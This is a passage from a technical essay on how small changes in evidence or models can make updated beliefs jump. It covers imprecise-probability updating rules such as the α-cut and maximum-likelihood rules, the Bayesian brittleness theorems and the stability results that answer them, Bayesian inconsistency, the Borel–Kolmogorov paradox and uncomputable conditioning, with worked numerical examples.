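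The credal sets for x = 1.99 and x = 2.01 are at most 0.02 apart, but the updated sets are about 0.5 apart. Suppose a maximin agent can buy the quantity for 1.5 after learning the evidence. Its worst-case gain is −0.5 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, so it buys only in the second. Requiring a margin of 0.2 before buying would not prevent this change, because the worst-case gain is never near 0.2.

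### Seven successes in nine trials

Cattaneo concedes that this example is artificial. A second example uses a popular statistical model for an agent that knows almost nothing about the chance of success in a series of trials. In each member of the credal set, the prior counts as one earlier trial with a success fraction t, and the set has a member for every t strictly between 0 and 1. Before any data, the probability of success on the next trial can be anything between 0 and 1. After 7 successes in 9 trials, it is (7 + t)/10, which lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

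Now suppose each report of a trial is wrong with a small probability ε. For any ε above zero, regular extension gives a range of 0 to 1 for the next trial, the same as before the data. This result comes from *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009).

To see why, take a member with a very small t, which is almost certain that successes practically never happen. If reports are always right, a single success refutes this view, and the member ends up near 0.7 like the others. If 1% of reports are wrong, 7 mistaken successes in 9 trials have a probability of

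36 × 0.01⁷ × 0.99² ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹³.

The competing explanation, that successes are common after all, contributes about t/7 to the probability that the member assigns to the data. After updating, the two explanations are equally likely when t is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². For smaller values of t, mistaken reports are the more likely explanation, and the set includes a member for every smaller value.

More data of the same kind would not help. Piatti and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of an outcome rises above zero only if at least one report could not have come from any other outcome. For example, if a medical test has any false positives, the lowest probability that the next patient is ill stays at zero no matter how many results are positive, but one positive result from a test without false positives would raise it.

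Small error rates have little effect on an agent with a single prior. Starting from a uniform prior, 7 successes in 9 trials give an estimate of 0.727 with perfect reports and 0.732 with a 1% error rate. Statisticians therefore often ignore such errors. Piatti and colleagues conclude that ignoring them is unsafe with sets of priors, and that models of weak prior belief should assume more than near-ignorance. For example, restricting t to values between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the lowest estimate at about 0.70 with a 1% error rate, but the agent must then assume before seeing any data that success has at least a 1% chance.

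The weight given to the priors also matters, even with perfect reports. In another of Cattaneo's examples, a maximin agent has seen 6 successes in 7 trials and must bet on the next one. Betting on success gains 1 if the trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, while betting on failure loses 1 if the trial succeeds and gains 4 if it fails. If the priors carry the weight of one trial, the worst-case expected payoffs are −0.25 for betting on success and −0.375 for betting on failure, so the agent bets on success. If they carry the weight of two trials, the values are −0.67 and −0.44, so it bets on failure. This is an ordinary switch between options at a tie, but it shows that a decision can still depend on an arbitrary choice of prior weight after a set of priors replaces a single one.

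### The α-cut rule

In both examples, the members that cause the jump are those that the evidence almost contradicts. Cattaneo's *α-cut rule* removes them:

1. Find U, the highest probability that any member gives to E.
2. Discard every member that gives E a probability below αU, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Condition the rest on E.

All remaining members give E a probability of at least αU, so step 3 is continuous. The cutoff has to be relative because any long series of observations is very improbable under every member.

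In the three-valued example, U is 1, since some members put all their probability on 1 and 3. The surviving members satisfy c + a ≥ α. For x below 2, the lowest updated mean comes from c − a = x − 2 together with the smallest permitted c + a, which gives

2 − (2 − x)/α for x between 2 − α and 2, and 1 for smaller x.

(The paper's text gives 0 for the smaller values, but the quantity is never below 1.) The jump therefore becomes a line of slope 1/α. At x = 1.99, the lowest updated mean is 1.98 for α = 0.5 and 1.9 for α = 0.1, but only 1 for α = 0.01. With α = 0.01, someone who knows x only to the nearest hundredth would still see the same flip.

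In the trial example, the rule with α = 0.01 gives these lowest probabilities of success:

| Error rate of the reports | Regular extension | α-cut rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.701 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.704 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.718 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.727 |

The figures rise because random errors pull the reported success rate towards one half, and the update corrects for that. A heavier prior can reverse the trend. In an example from *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2013), with priors worth two trials and data showing 7 successes in 10, the lowest probability falls from 0.585 without errors to 0.567 with a 10% error rate. There is no jump at an error rate of zero in either case.

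The α-cut rule also lets an agent learn when it starts from complete ignorance, which natural and regular extension do not. If the credal set contains every possible prior over the chance of success, then after 7 successes in 9 trials with perfect reports, the rule with α = 0.01 puts the probability of success on the next trial between about 0.29 and 0.99.

### Why the set has to be convex

Step 2 of the rule is a cutoff, so it could introduce a new jump. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent has two models that assign the evidence probabilities of 50% and 5%. The rule only just keeps the second model. If that model's probability for the evidence were 4.99%, the rule would discard it and leave the agent with one model.

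Convexity prevents this because a convex set also contains every mixture of the two models. When the second model narrowly fails the cutoff, a mixture with only 0.02% weight on the first model still passes. Conditioning raises that weight to about 0.2%, so the mixture is almost identical to the model that the rule discarded.

Cattaneo's proof uses the same idea for any two nearby credal sets. Take a member that survives in the first set. The second set has a member within a small distance δ of it, which may fall just short of the second set's cutoff. Mixing in a little of the second set's best-fitting member fixes this, and the weight required is at most about

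(1 + α)δ / ((1 − α)U),

which goes to zero with δ. An agent that applies the cutoff to a finite list of separate models, without their mixtures, loses this protection.

### What the α-cut rule costs

Updating by the α-cut rule can violate *coherence*, which requires prior and updated beliefs to fit together when the agent uses them to price bets. In the three-valued example with x = 1.99 and α = 0.1, the lowest mean after the evidence is 1.9, so the agent would buy the quantity for 1.85. Suppose it could agree to this purchase in advance, with the deal cancelled if the value turned out to be 2. One member of the set assigns 1% to the value 1 and 99% to 2, so under that member the deal is worth 0.01 × (1 − 1.85) = −0.0085. A maximin agent would therefore pay up to 0.0085 to be barred from a purchase that it will want to make later.

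In the example, coherence requires the lowest updated mean to be 1 for every x below 2 and x for every x above 2. The lowest mean therefore jumps from 1 to 2 at x = 2, so no continuous updating rule can be coherent here. Cattaneo notes that coherence is also incompatible with learning from a vacuous set of priors.

The order of the evidence can also matter. Suppose a machine has either a sensor fault or a motor fault, and the agent's credal set contains every mixture of the two hypotheses. A sensor fault always produces the first symptom, and a motor fault produces it 5% of the time. For the second symptom, these probabilities are reversed. Together the symptoms favour neither hypothesis, so an agent with α = 0.1 that learns of both at once still has probabilities for a motor fault ranging from 0 to 100%. If it updates on the first symptom and then the second, the range is 0 to 95%. In the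 other order, the range is 5% to 100%.

The agent can avoid this by recording how well each member of the set has fitted all the evidence so far, and discarding members only when it has to decide. Cattaneo shows that this version is continuous as well, but a credal set alone then no longer fully describes the agent's belief.

The rule is also vulnerable to hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose an agent has seen 100 coin tosses, and someone adds the hypothesis that exactly this sequence had to occur. This hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the rule discards the fair-coin hypothesis. Mixtures of the two survive only if they give the added hypothesis a probability close to 1 after updating. A Bayesian would give such a hypothesis a tiny prior weight, but members of a credal set have no weights.

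If the designers fix a finite list of models before seeing the data, they can bound the risk of discarding the true one. When the data come from the true model, the ratio of a rival's likelihood to the true model's is at most 1 on average. The ratio therefore exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. With ten rivals and α = 0.001, the chance of discarding the true model is at most 1%. Reducing α lowers this risk but makes the response to small changes steeper.

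### Keeping only the best-fitting members

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a stricter rule, *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the members of the set that give the evidence the highest probability and conditions those on the evidence. This removes the jump in the three-valued example, where the lowest updated mean becomes x. But the updated values can jump when two members fit the evidence almost equally well.

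An example from Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shows how. A state is good with a known probability β, and a signal reports the state correctly with an unknown accuracy λ. Let λ lie between 60% and 90%, and suppose the signal reads "good". The probability of this reading is

(1 − β) + λ(2β − 1),

which increases with λ if β is above ½ and decreases with λ if β is below ½. At β = 0.501, the rule keeps only the 90% accuracy, and the updated probability of a good state is 0.900. At β = 0.499, it keeps only the 60% accuracy, and the updated probability is 0.599. Yet at β = 0.501, the two accuracies give the reading almost the same probability, 50.08% and 50.02%.

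Cheng proposes a compromise, *relative maximum-likelihood updating*, which moves every member a fixed fraction κ of the way towards the best-fitting members before conditioning. When κ = 0, the rule simply conditions every member, and when κ = 1, it is maximum-likelihood updating. The next table compares the rules on both examples, with α and κ set to 0.1.

| Rule | Lowest updated mean at x = 1.99 and x = 2.01 | Lowest updated probability at β = 0.499 and β = 0.501 |
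|---|---|---|
| Regular extension | 1 and 2.01 | 0.599 and 0.601 |
| α-cut | 1.90 and 2.01 | 0.599 and 0.601 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.99 and 2.01 | 0.599 and 0.900 |
| Relative maximum likelihood | 1.91 and 2.01 | 0.599 and 0.631 |

Cheng's rule moves some members of the set towards others. This makes the jump at near-ties smaller but does not remove it, because the members that the others move towards still change abruptly.

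A small change in the updating rule can also matter. Economists have studied senders who use deliberately ambiguous signals to influence a receiver. In one example, such a scheme earns the sender more than any unambiguous one if the receiver conditions every probability in the set on the signal. Cheng shows that for any κ above zero, however small, the scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one. Cheng also constructs a scheme in which each signal has the same overall probability under every possible signalling device. The receiver then has no reason to discard any probability from the set, so the sender's advantage no longer depends on κ.

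### Plans made before the evidence

Conditioning every member of the set is coherent for bets, but it does not ensure that a maximin agent sticks to its plans. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which an agent must guess whether a quantity is 0 or 1. The agent knows that the probability of 1 is ⅔, and will see a signal whose relation to the quantity is entirely unknown. The best plan is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. After either signal, however, the conditional probability of 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the updated agent tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. The agent can foresee this change of mind.

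Grünwald and Halpern attribute the conflict to a confusion between two games. The agent should ignore the signal if an adversary picks the distribution before the signal arrives, but condition on the signal if the adversary picks the distribution afterwards.

The infra-Bayesian update preserves the original plan. Each member keeps its probability of the evidence as a scale factor, and its expected payoff if the evidence had not occurred as an offset. The agent therefore still guesses 1. In the three-valued example, any member under which the evidence was very unlikely now has little weight. If the agent gets nothing when the value is 2, the worst-case value of buying at 1.5 changes only from −0.005 to 0.015 as x goes from 1.99 to 2.01. The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on what it would have received in situations it knows did not occur.

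### Dilation is not discontinuity

Evidence can also make an agent's range of probabilities wider, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called *dilation*, and people sometimes take it for a form of instability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, p, is between 40% and 60%. The agent learns only that the two coins landed the same way up. The probability of two heads is p/2 and that of two tails is (1 − p)/2, so the probability that the fair coin landed heads is now

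(p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p.

The agent's probability for the fair coin has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 40% to 60%. Learning that the coins differ would have produced the same range.

The updated range equals the range of the second coin's bias. If that range shrinks to 49–51%, so does the updated one, and if the second coin is exactly fair, there is no dilation. Every member gives the evidence a probability of ½, which is well above zero, so the continuity theorem for regular extension applies. Neither the α-cut rule nor maximum-likelihood updating reduces dilation, because this probability is the same for every member.

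*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives a more extreme case. The world's greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler, nobody knows the odds, and a witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Conditioning every probability in the set on this report widens the probability of heads from ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. *Dempster's rule*, an older alternative, instead divides the highest probability of "heads and the report is true" by the highest probability of "the report is true". If the relation between the coin and the fight is also unknown, these are ½ and 1, so the probability of heads stays at ½. But the same calculation gives the boxer a chance of exactly ½, although a coin toss is no evidence about fighting. Gong and Meng argue that no automatic rule can settle such cases, because each rule adds a different assumption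 where the model is incomplete.

De Cooman and Zaffalon point out in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations* that missing data can cause dilation in practice. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, a test detects it perfectly, and one patient's result is missing. If the agent has no idea why results go missing, the patient's probability of disease could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the agent knows that between 10% and 20% of results go missing among both ill and healthy patients, the range is only about 0.5% to 2%. The agent can therefore reduce dilation by finding out how the evidence reached it, whereas in the trial example only an error rate of exactly zero prevents the collapse under regular extension.

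### Repeated updating

Continuity becomes more useful when an agent updates many times. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, treat an update as a function that maps each credal set to a credal set. If the function is continuous and the state space is compact, the update leaves at least one credal set unchanged.

A stronger result holds if the continuous update is also *monotone*, meaning that enlarging the initial set never removes anything from the updated one. If the update turns every credal set between a smallest set A and a largest set B into another set in that range, then repeatedly updating A and B gives two sequences that converge to the smallest and largest sets in the range that the update leaves unchanged. Repeatedly updating any other set in the range gives results that stay between these two sequences. Without continuity,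 the smallest and largest unchanged sets still exist, but repeatedly updating A and B may not converge to them.

Regular extension is monotone as long as the smaller set has a member that gives the evidence positive probability, but it can be discontinuous. The α-cut rule is continuous but not monotone, because adding a member that fits the evidence better can make the rule discard others from the updated set. The stronger result therefore does not apply to the α-cut rule, and it applies to regular extension only when the lowest probability that the set gives the evidence is positive.

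Continuity also does not guarantee that the agent learns anything. If every hypothesis gives the evidence positive probability, an agent who starts with the set of all priors still has that set after conditioning. Caprio and colleagues also show that conditioning two priors on the same evidence does not reduce their disagreement, measured by the ratio of their odds. If one prior gives a hypothesis odds of 1:1 and another gives it 9:1, evidence that multiplies both odds by ten changes them to 10:1 and 90:1, which still differ by a factor of nine.

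The starting set stops mattering only if the update shrinks the distance between credal sets. Caprio and colleagues prove that the update does this for certain systems that change randomly over time, if every model the agent considers brings any two distributions together at a rate of at least λ. All starting sets then converge to the same limit. If the agent's one-step models are wrong by at most c per unit of time, the limit moves by at most c/λ.

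The limit can still be a wide range. In one of the paper's examples, a system switches between two states, and the agent considers two models of how fast it switches. In the long run, one model puts the system in the second state 25% of the time and the other 75%. Here λ is 4, so differences between starting sets shrink by 98% in one unit of time, and a modelling error of 0.04 per unit moves the limit by at most 0.01. But the limiting set contains every probability from 25% to 75%, and further repetition does not narrow it.

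## Bayesian conclusions that reverse in infinite spaces

The credal sets in the last section jumped because some of their members assigned the evidence almost no probability. With a single prior, a small change doesn't make the posterior jump, but the posterior becomes more sensitive to such changes as the evidence becomes less probable. In a continuous space, even the correct model assigns almost no probability to any precise reading.

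When there are only a few possible outcomes, small errors in the assumptions usually cause only small errors in the conclusions. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the trick coin is 1/(1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰), or about 0.91. If the ordinary coins actually land tails 51% of the time, but an analyst thinks that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins, the analyst will calculate 0.912 when the correct probability is 0.925.

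### A gap around the data

Their next example has a continuous outcome. An analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and has a single reading of ½, accurate to within a tiny error. In model A, a parameter θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the density of a reading x is

(1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ)) x^(1/(1−θ)).

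When θ is close to 0 or 1, most readings are close to θ. The model is symmetric, so the estimated mean is ½ before and after the reading.

Model B is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it cuts the density in a narrow gap around ½ to a billionth of its former value (and rescales the rest slightly). With a gap 0.001 wide, the analysis goes as follows:

1. The gap never held more than 0.075% of the probability, so for every θ the two models' distributions are within 0.00075 of each other in total variation.
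2. Under model A, middling values of θ explain a reading of ½ well. Values above 0.999 explain it badly, because they put nearly all readings close to 1.
3. Under model B, the middling values explain it even worse. The odds are now about 1,200 to 1 that θ is above 0.999.
4. The estimated mean is therefore about 0.998.

A third model exempts the lowest values of θ instead of the highest, and it gives an estimate close to 0. In each case the reading has to be precise enough to lie entirely inside the gap.

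Before the reading, the chance that it would land in the gap was 0.04% under model A and about 5 in 10 billion under model B. The two models' predictions were nearly identical except in the gap, which is where the reading landed. Someone had to know the reading before building model B, since a gap around ½ has almost no effect if the reading is 0.6.

If model A is correct, an agent that adopts model B in advance therefore has an expected squared error at most about 0.0008 above the best possible, by the total variation argument used earlier for control problems. But in the rare case where the reading lands in the gap, its estimate is off by almost ½.

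### What the brittleness theorems cover

The general theorem keeps the prior over θ fixed and changes the distribution of a single reading for each θ by at most α, measured in total variation or in the Prokhorov metric, which corresponds to weak convergence. The main condition is that no distribution in the model puts a lump of probability on one point, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. Then, for every α above zero, once the readings are precise enough, the nearby models' posterior estimates cover the whole range that the prior allowed. This holds for any quantity of interest, any data and any number of readings.

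More readings do not help because the probability of a sample is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a gap around just one reading can make the probability of the whole sample arbitrarily small. In the example, the factor of a billion is small enough that two more readings near the middle, but outside the gap, would make ordinary values of θ the most probable again. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the density in the gap, and if the density is zero, no further data can make those values probable again.

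A second theorem, from *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), concerns analysts who can specify only part of a prior. The unknown distribution again lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst specifies beliefs about its first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵏ). Many priors match those beliefs. Under mild conditions, the posterior means from these priors spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 as the readings become more precise, however large k is. But the answers are stable if only finitely many features of the prior are left open.

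How precise do the readings have to be? Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, prove that for a single reading with error δ, and a uniform prior over the possible moments, the highest posterior mean is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

For this lower bound to guarantee a value of 0.9, δ has to be about 10⁻⁶ with one moment, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with two and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with ten. No instrument achieves the precision required for ten moments. Brittleness may still appear with coarser data, since the formula gives only a lower bound, but the formula does not show that an analyst who specifies ten moments has a practical problem.

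### Why discretising does not remove the problem

Owhadi and colleagues note that their theorems already assume finite precision, so the problem can also arise with real data, which have finitely many digits. The reversal happens at every precision beyond some threshold, not just in the limit, so a sufficiently fine grid behaves like the continuum.

Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over a grid. Emptying one cell changes the distribution by 0.1 if there are ten cells, but by a millionth if there are a million. On a fixed grid with positive probability in every cell, a small enough error in the model has little effect on the conclusion, so discretising replaces the discontinuity with a steep slope. But the error must be smaller than the probability of a single cell, and few people know a model that accurately when the grid is fine.

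Owhadi and colleagues note that fixing the resolution with a coarse grid allows priors that are robust to small changes and still converge nearly to the truth, with some accuracy lost to rounding. They suggest that robust inference with limited information may call for simpler, coarser models.

### Objections to the brittleness results

The most common objection is that the nearby model is chosen to fit the data. *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts the proof but argues for this reason that it does not imply a breakdown of Bayesian inference. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any Bayesian sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all such analysis. They add that we can't just exclude models that depend on the data "too much", because the only test of "too much" seems to be whether the answer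 changes.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because dependence on the data does not always produce brittleness. Suppose 100 tosses of a coin give 50 heads. With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin's chance of heads is above 60% is about 2.1%. If we replace 1% of the prior with the distribution that raises this probability most, it rises only to about 3.1%, even though we chose that distribution after seeing the data. This case differs from model B because contaminating the prior leaves the likelihoods unchanged, whereas model B changes the probability of the observed reading under each hypothesis.

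The objection also loses force when there are many readings, because the two models are close for one reading but far apart for 10,000. Suppose the density in the gap is exactly zero for θ below 0.999, and someone fixes the gap's position before seeing any data. If model A is correct and θ is ½, the chance that at least one of 10,000 readings lands in the gap is over 99.9%. A single reading there makes the agent permanently rule out every θ below 0.999.

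Others object that the perturbed models are unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. To test this, Owhadi and colleagues require every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. They ask for the probability that a reading exceeds ¾, knowing only that the unknown distribution's mean is ⅜ on average. The highest prior estimate is 0.5, reached by a prior that puts half its weight on distributions concentrated at ¾ and half on distributions concentrated at 0. If the first group gives the data α times the reference probability and the second gives it 1/α times, the odds after the data are α² to 1:

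| α | Highest posterior estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

If the limit applies to each reading separately, the factors multiply. With a tolerance of 10% per reading, the highest estimate is 0.87 after ten readings and above 0.9999 after fifty.

When α is 1, the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the answer is robust but the agent learns nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. The example shows that differences in likelihood produce both the ability to learn and the sensitivity to assumptions. However, the priors in it share only one average, so they are not close in any ordinary sense, and it is not surprising that they lead to different conclusions after the data are observed.

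A third objection is that the theorems take the worst case after the data arrive, whereas an agent choosing a method in advance should care how the method performs over all the data it might see. Owhadi and colleagues concede that their bounds are not the only measure of robustness. In later work, Owhadi and Scovel ask whether a small change in the prior causes only a small change in the distribution of posteriors when the data are drawn at random.

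The answer depends on whether the prior is *consistent*, that is, whether the posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate. As with the guardrail theorem for independent observations, a tiny prior weight on the truth is enough, but zero weight is not. If a prior gives no weight to anything near the truth, we can make its posterior converge there by mixing in a one-in-a-million weight on a second prior concentrated around the truth. The original and mixed priors are a millionth apart in total variation, but with enough data their posteriors almost never agree. This result does not depend on choosing a model after seeing the data.

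Robustness in this sense is possible if the set of parameters is compact, the truth is in the model, and the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of every parameter. If the set is not compact, the prior must give some neighbourhoods arbitrarily little weight, and a tiny change in the prior can reduce that weight to zero.

### Stability theorems for Bayesian inverse problems

An *inverse problem* involves inferring a cause from noisy measurements of its effects, such as the permeability of rock from the water pressure in a few boreholes. Mathematicians have proved that Bayesian answers to these problems are stable under broad conditions, which seems at first to contradict the brittleness theorems.

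Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, keeps the model fixed and varies the data. The posterior changes continuously with the data, in total variation, if:

- every possible reading has positive likelihood under every parameter value;
- the likelihood has a finite average under the prior;
- for each parameter value, some limit on the likelihood holds for all readings at once, and these limits have a finite average too;
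- the likelihood changes continuously with the reading.

Ordinary Gaussian noise on finitely many measurements satisfies all four conditions, even if the link from cause to effect is a computer program that nobody can analyse. *A Bayesian approach to inverse problems in spaces of measures* (2025) proves a similar result for problems where the unknown is a measure.

A posterior that is continuous in this sense can still change steeply with the data. In one of Latz's examples, an instrument outputs the cube of a noisy signal, and the posterior mean is half the cube root of the reading. Changing the reading from 0 to 0.001 moves the mean by 0.05, 50 times the change in the reading. Changing it from 0 to 0.000001 moves the mean by 0.005, or 5,000 times the change.

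Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, keeps the data fixed and varies the prior. Let Z be the average likelihood of the data under the prior, with the likelihood scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Then

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where both distances are in total variation. More informative data rule out more of the prior, so Z falls and the bound weakens. To see this, take a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads and a second prior with a hole between 0.499 and 0.501. The priors are 0.002 apart. If exactly half of the tosses land heads, the posteriors differ as follows:

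| Tosses | Z | Bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 3.2 (no constraint) | 0.95 |

More data therefore make the posterior more sensitive to the prior in one sense, while "washing out" the prior in another. After a million tosses, the posteriors are almost as far apart as possible in total variation, but each puts nearly all its probability within about 0.002 of ½. An agent can ignore this difference if it needs only a rough estimate of the chance, but not if its choice depends on whether the chance lies between 0.499 and 0.501.

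Sprungk's upper bound allows sensitivity to grow as Z falls but doesn't prove that it does. The lower bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) show that, in general, sensitivity must grow as Z falls.

### Why both sets of results are true

Sprungk explains that the brittleness and stability theorems measure the distance between models differently. The brittleness theorem compares the distributions of readings for each θ and takes the largest difference over θ, so a big change in the density adds little to this distance if it affects only a few readings. Stability requires a distance that averages the difference in likelihood over θ for each reading, then takes the largest value over readings.

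In the gap example, the first distance is at most 0.00075 and shrinks with the gap. The second is about 0.42 however narrow the gap is, because at a reading of ½ nearly every θ loses nearly all of its likelihood. The average likelihood density of that reading under model A is also about 0.42. Sprungk's bound for changes in the likelihood divides the second distance by this average, which gives 1, the largest possible distance, so the reversal is consistent with the stability theorem.

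This is also consistent with Latz's theorem, which guarantees that the posterior is stable under changes in the data, but not under changes in the model. If we smooth the edges of the gap, model B satisfies all four of the theorem's conditions for readings between 0.1 and 0.9, so its posterior changes continuously with the reading over that range, though very fast near the gap. (At readings of exactly 0 or 1, the average likelihood is infinite in both models.)

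The usual way of checking a model is closer to measuring the first distance. If someone compares model A's predictions with 1,000 test readings, there is only about a one-in-three chance that any reading lands in the gap. Assumptions about the instrument can do more to prevent the reversal. Suppose that under every θ there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the reading is a random number between 0 and 1. The likelihood in the gap is then at least 0.001, and after a reading of ½ the odds are over 600 to 1 that θ is below 0.999, even in model B.

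The agent needs an upper limit on the likelihood as well as a lower one. A lower limit alone still allows a model in which, for θ above 0.999, 0.1% of the probability is moved into an interval of width 10⁻⁸ around the reading. The density there would be about 100,000, and high values of θ would again dominate the posterior. The agent can justify an upper limit if it knows that its sensor's noise has some minimum spread.

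A natural alternative is to measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. It is infinite if one model rules out something that the other allows. Owhadi and colleagues object that finite data cannot verify closeness in this sense, and that when the unknown is a function, most pairs of distributions are infinitely far apart. Requiring a small divergence would not prevent the reversal in their example either, because with a gap 0.001 wide, the divergence of model B from model A is at most about 0.015 for any θ.

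### Priors that never converge on the truth

More data may not help if a model excludes the true distribution. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assumes a normal distribution. With enough data, the analyst learns the correct mean and standard deviation, and then puts the chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean at about 2 in a billion. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, that chance can be as high as 1 in 36.

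In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that a reasonable-looking prior can fail even though it gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth. An agent estimates a location θ from readings that each equal θ plus an error. It knows only that the error distribution is symmetric around zero. It uses a normal prior for θ and, for the error distribution, a standard flexible prior (a symmetrised Dirichlet process) centred on a heavy-tailed bell curve such as the Cauchy. For some true error distributions, the posterior never settles on θ.

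A simplified case shows why. Suppose θ is 0 and the errors fall in two narrow bands around −3 and 3, equally often. The flexible prior generates only distributions that put all their probability on separate points, which implies that errors will repeat exactly. When they don't, the agent in effect judges θ as if the errors came from the Cauchy curve. That curve fits best when it is centred near one band, with the other band's readings as outliers, which puts θ at about 2.83 or −2.83. Each pair of readings, one from each band, multiplies the odds of either value over 0 by 2.8, so after 100 evenly split readings the factor is about 10²².

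Which wrong value the agent favours depends on which band has more readings so far, and each extra reading on one side multiplies the odds by about 34. In a long series, the band with more readings changes repeatedly, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one wrong value to near-certainty in the other. If the prior were centred on a normal curve, the best fit would be the average of the readings, and the agent would find the true value.

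The agent cannot foresee this failure. Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to eventually converging on the truth. The theorem allows exceptions with prior probability zero, and an infinite space can contain a great many of them. Freedman proved in 1965 that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, convergence fails for most pairs of a prior and a truth, in a topological sense of "most". That sense is debatable, because a topologically large set can still have probability zero. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, nevertheless counts Freedman's theorem and the brittleness results among the challenges that Bayesians have not answered. Wasserman argues that in problems with many dimensions, statisticians must choose between representing their beliefs and having guarantees about how often their methods succeed.

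### Evidence with probability zero

Because the readings so far had a small error, the evidence always had positive probability under some hypothesis. If the agent learns an exact value of a continuous quantity, the formula p(X and E)/p(E) becomes 0/0. The natural remedy is to condition on a small region around the value and let the region shrink, but the answer can depend on the region's shape, a problem known as the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*.

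Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere on a globe, and the agent learns that it lies on a particular great circle through the poles. How likely is the point to be within 30° of the equator?

- If the agent learned this from an instrument that measures longitude, the point lies in two thin wedges that are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles. Half of their area is within 30° of the equator, so the probability is ½.
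- If the instrument measures the distance from the circle, the point lies in a band of constant width. A third of the band is within 30° of the equator, so the probability is ⅓.

Both answers hold no matter how precise the instrument is. An agent offered a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the point is within 30° of the equator would accept in the first case and refuse in the second, with the same prior and apparently the same evidence.

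The same paradox arises with two numbers instead of a sphere. Suppose the numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that they are equal. The expected value of each is ½ if the agent learned that their difference is 0, but ⅔ if it learned that their ratio is 1, because a given error in the ratio allows a bigger difference when the numbers are large.

A prior determines conditional probabilities only for almost every value of the data, so it does not fix them at any single value of a continuous quantity. Latz addresses this by including the likelihood for every reading in the problem's definition. This is natural for noisy measurements, because the noise model describes how the evidence was obtained. For exact measurements, someone has to choose among many versions of the posterior that fit the prior equally well.

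### Conditional probabilities that no program can compute

In *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010), Ackerman, Freer and Roy prove that no general algorithm for conditioning exists, however much time it is given. They construct two random quantities that can both be generated by a program to any precision, and show that no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

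A computable function of a real number has to be continuous, because a program can read only finitely many digits of the number before it prints an approximate answer. It prints the same approximation for every other number that starts with those digits.

Conditional probabilities need not be continuous. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. After heads they pick a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and after tails they pick a fraction in that range, with every fraction having some chance. An agent that knows the number exactly can be certain of tails if it is a fraction and of heads otherwise. But any finite string of digits is compatible with both, so the conditional probability of heads jumps at every point. An agent that sees 0.333333 may be very confident that the number is ⅓, because if ⅓ has a 1% chance after tails, the odds on tails are already at least 10,000 to 1. The next digit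 could still be a 4, though, and no program can tell from the digits when it has seen enough to be certain how the coin landed.

Ackerman and colleagues also show that conditioning can be uncomputable even without the jumps, by constructing an example whose conditional distribution is continuous everywhere. *On computability and disintegration* (2015) shows that conditioning in such continuous cases is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a converging sequence without knowing how fast it converges.

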